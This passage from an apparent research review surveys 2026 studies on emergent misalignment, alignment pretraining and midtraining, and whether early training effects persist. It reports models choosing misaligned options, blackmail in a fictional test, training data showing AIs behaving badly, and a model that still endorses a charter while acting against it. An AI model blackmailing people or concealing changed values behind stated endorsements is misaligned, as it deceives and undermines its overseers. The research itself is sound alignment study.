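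The evidence is stronger for causes that developers can control. Schreiber and Goldstein examined checkpoints and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven cases of misalignment, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the coding skill. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment. The training data mattered even more. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models they tried misaligned, and early stopping could not prevent this without a larger loss of skill.

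Less obvious features of the data also matter. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misalignment dropped significantly when the researchers changed the format of the training examples from requests for advice to coding, or the reverse. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly, and behavior followed the most recent training rather than showing a lasting influence from early training.

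In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice. They varied the learning-rate schedule to look for runs that learned the advice equally well but remained better aligned, and found no meaningful difference in alignment. This supports low path dependence for one model and one dataset, at least over the training paths that those schedules produced.

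### Whether pretraining still shows

Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI, including stories of machines that turn against people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects behavior by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text, another on text with most discussion of AI removed, and two others on ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents. For one of these two, the synthetic documents described AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations, and for the other, they described AIs behaving badly.

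The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. On questions related to the synthetic documents, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time, the filtered model 31 percent, the model with bad examples 51 percent and the model with good examples 9 percent. On questions from sources that the synthetic documents did not cover, good examples still lowered the rate from 40 to 6 percent.

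All four models then went through the same further training, first on written conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model then chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time, and the model with good examples 9 percent. The earlier text still made a large difference after identical later training, so the result bears on the kind of path dependence that comes from which events occurred.

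Tice and colleagues did only one pretraining run per condition because each took about 20,000 hours of GPU time, so these runs alone can't rule out a lucky seed as the cause of the gap. They also took the ordinary model and added the good examples only in the last 1 percent of its training. After the common phase, this version chose the misaligned option 15.2 percent of the time, close to the 13.2 percent for models that saw such examples throughout. A lucky pretraining seed can't explain the late version's result, because it shared the ordinary model's pretraining run.

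The model trained on bad examples shows that inspecting a model partway through training can mislead. It was the worst of the four before the common phase, but afterward it did better than the ordinary model. Its early training had a lasting effect, but the opposite of the one an earlier inspection would have suggested. Tice and colleagues suspect that exposure to clear examples of bad behavior made that behavior easier for later training to suppress.

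Other experiments also found lasting effects. *Model spec midtraining* (2026) studied *midtraining*, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning, and found that two models with identical fine-tuning acquired different values when their midtraining documents explained the desired behavior differently. In these experiments, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that such documents lowered the misalignment rate, averaged over four seeds, at every amount of fine-tuning from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs to reduce the rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65 to 19 percent. In that paper's experiments, improvements of this kind lasted through reinforcement learning.

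In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They introduced rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals at the start, after 20 percent of pretraining, after 60 percent, or never. All the models then received the same instruction training. With ordinary text generation, models given this material after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining were the hardest to provoke into harmful answers. With a generation method that steers away from harmful continuations, an early start worked best. A later start also meant less safety material in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate timing, but the results with ordinary generation show that more material wasn't always better.

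### The case that later training dominates

Several results suggest that these early effects are easy to erase. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some copies of a model with about 110 billion weights on documents about AIs that follow a charter of fair rules, and other copies on documents about AIs that choose the cheapest crew. They then trained both groups on 8,192 examples in which the two principles led to the same choice. In new cases where the principles conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time.

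Up to this point the experiment is a clear case of path dependence. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter. After this change, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, despite having trained on 190 million tokens about it. Most conditions had only one seed, but the same pattern appeared in models of other sizes.

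In Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), *Alignment midtraining for animals*, training on about 3,000 documents raised a small model's score on a test of compassion toward animals to 77 percent, compared with 40 percent for question-and-answer training. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training, even though the later training did not contradict the earlier lesson. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up the work of Tice and colleagues, and Baines and colleagues report that the effects tended to disappear when models learned to reason. Late training can also have broad benefits. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of alignment tests, including in areas outside the training.

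I think later training dominates when it bears directly on the behavior. Earlier training can still decide the outcome when later training leaves it open, as in the 8,192 ambiguous examples, much as the starting weights decide a regression model's predictions on inputs that its data don't constrain. Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail similarly. They say Claude's safety training consisted mostly of conversations and didn't fully cover situations where the model could act, so it behaved there as it had learned to in pretraining. The animal experiment fits this account badly, because unrelated training erased the effect.

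A change in behavior may also be hard to notice in conversation. After the 164 examples had reversed the charter-trained model's choices, the model still explained the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.
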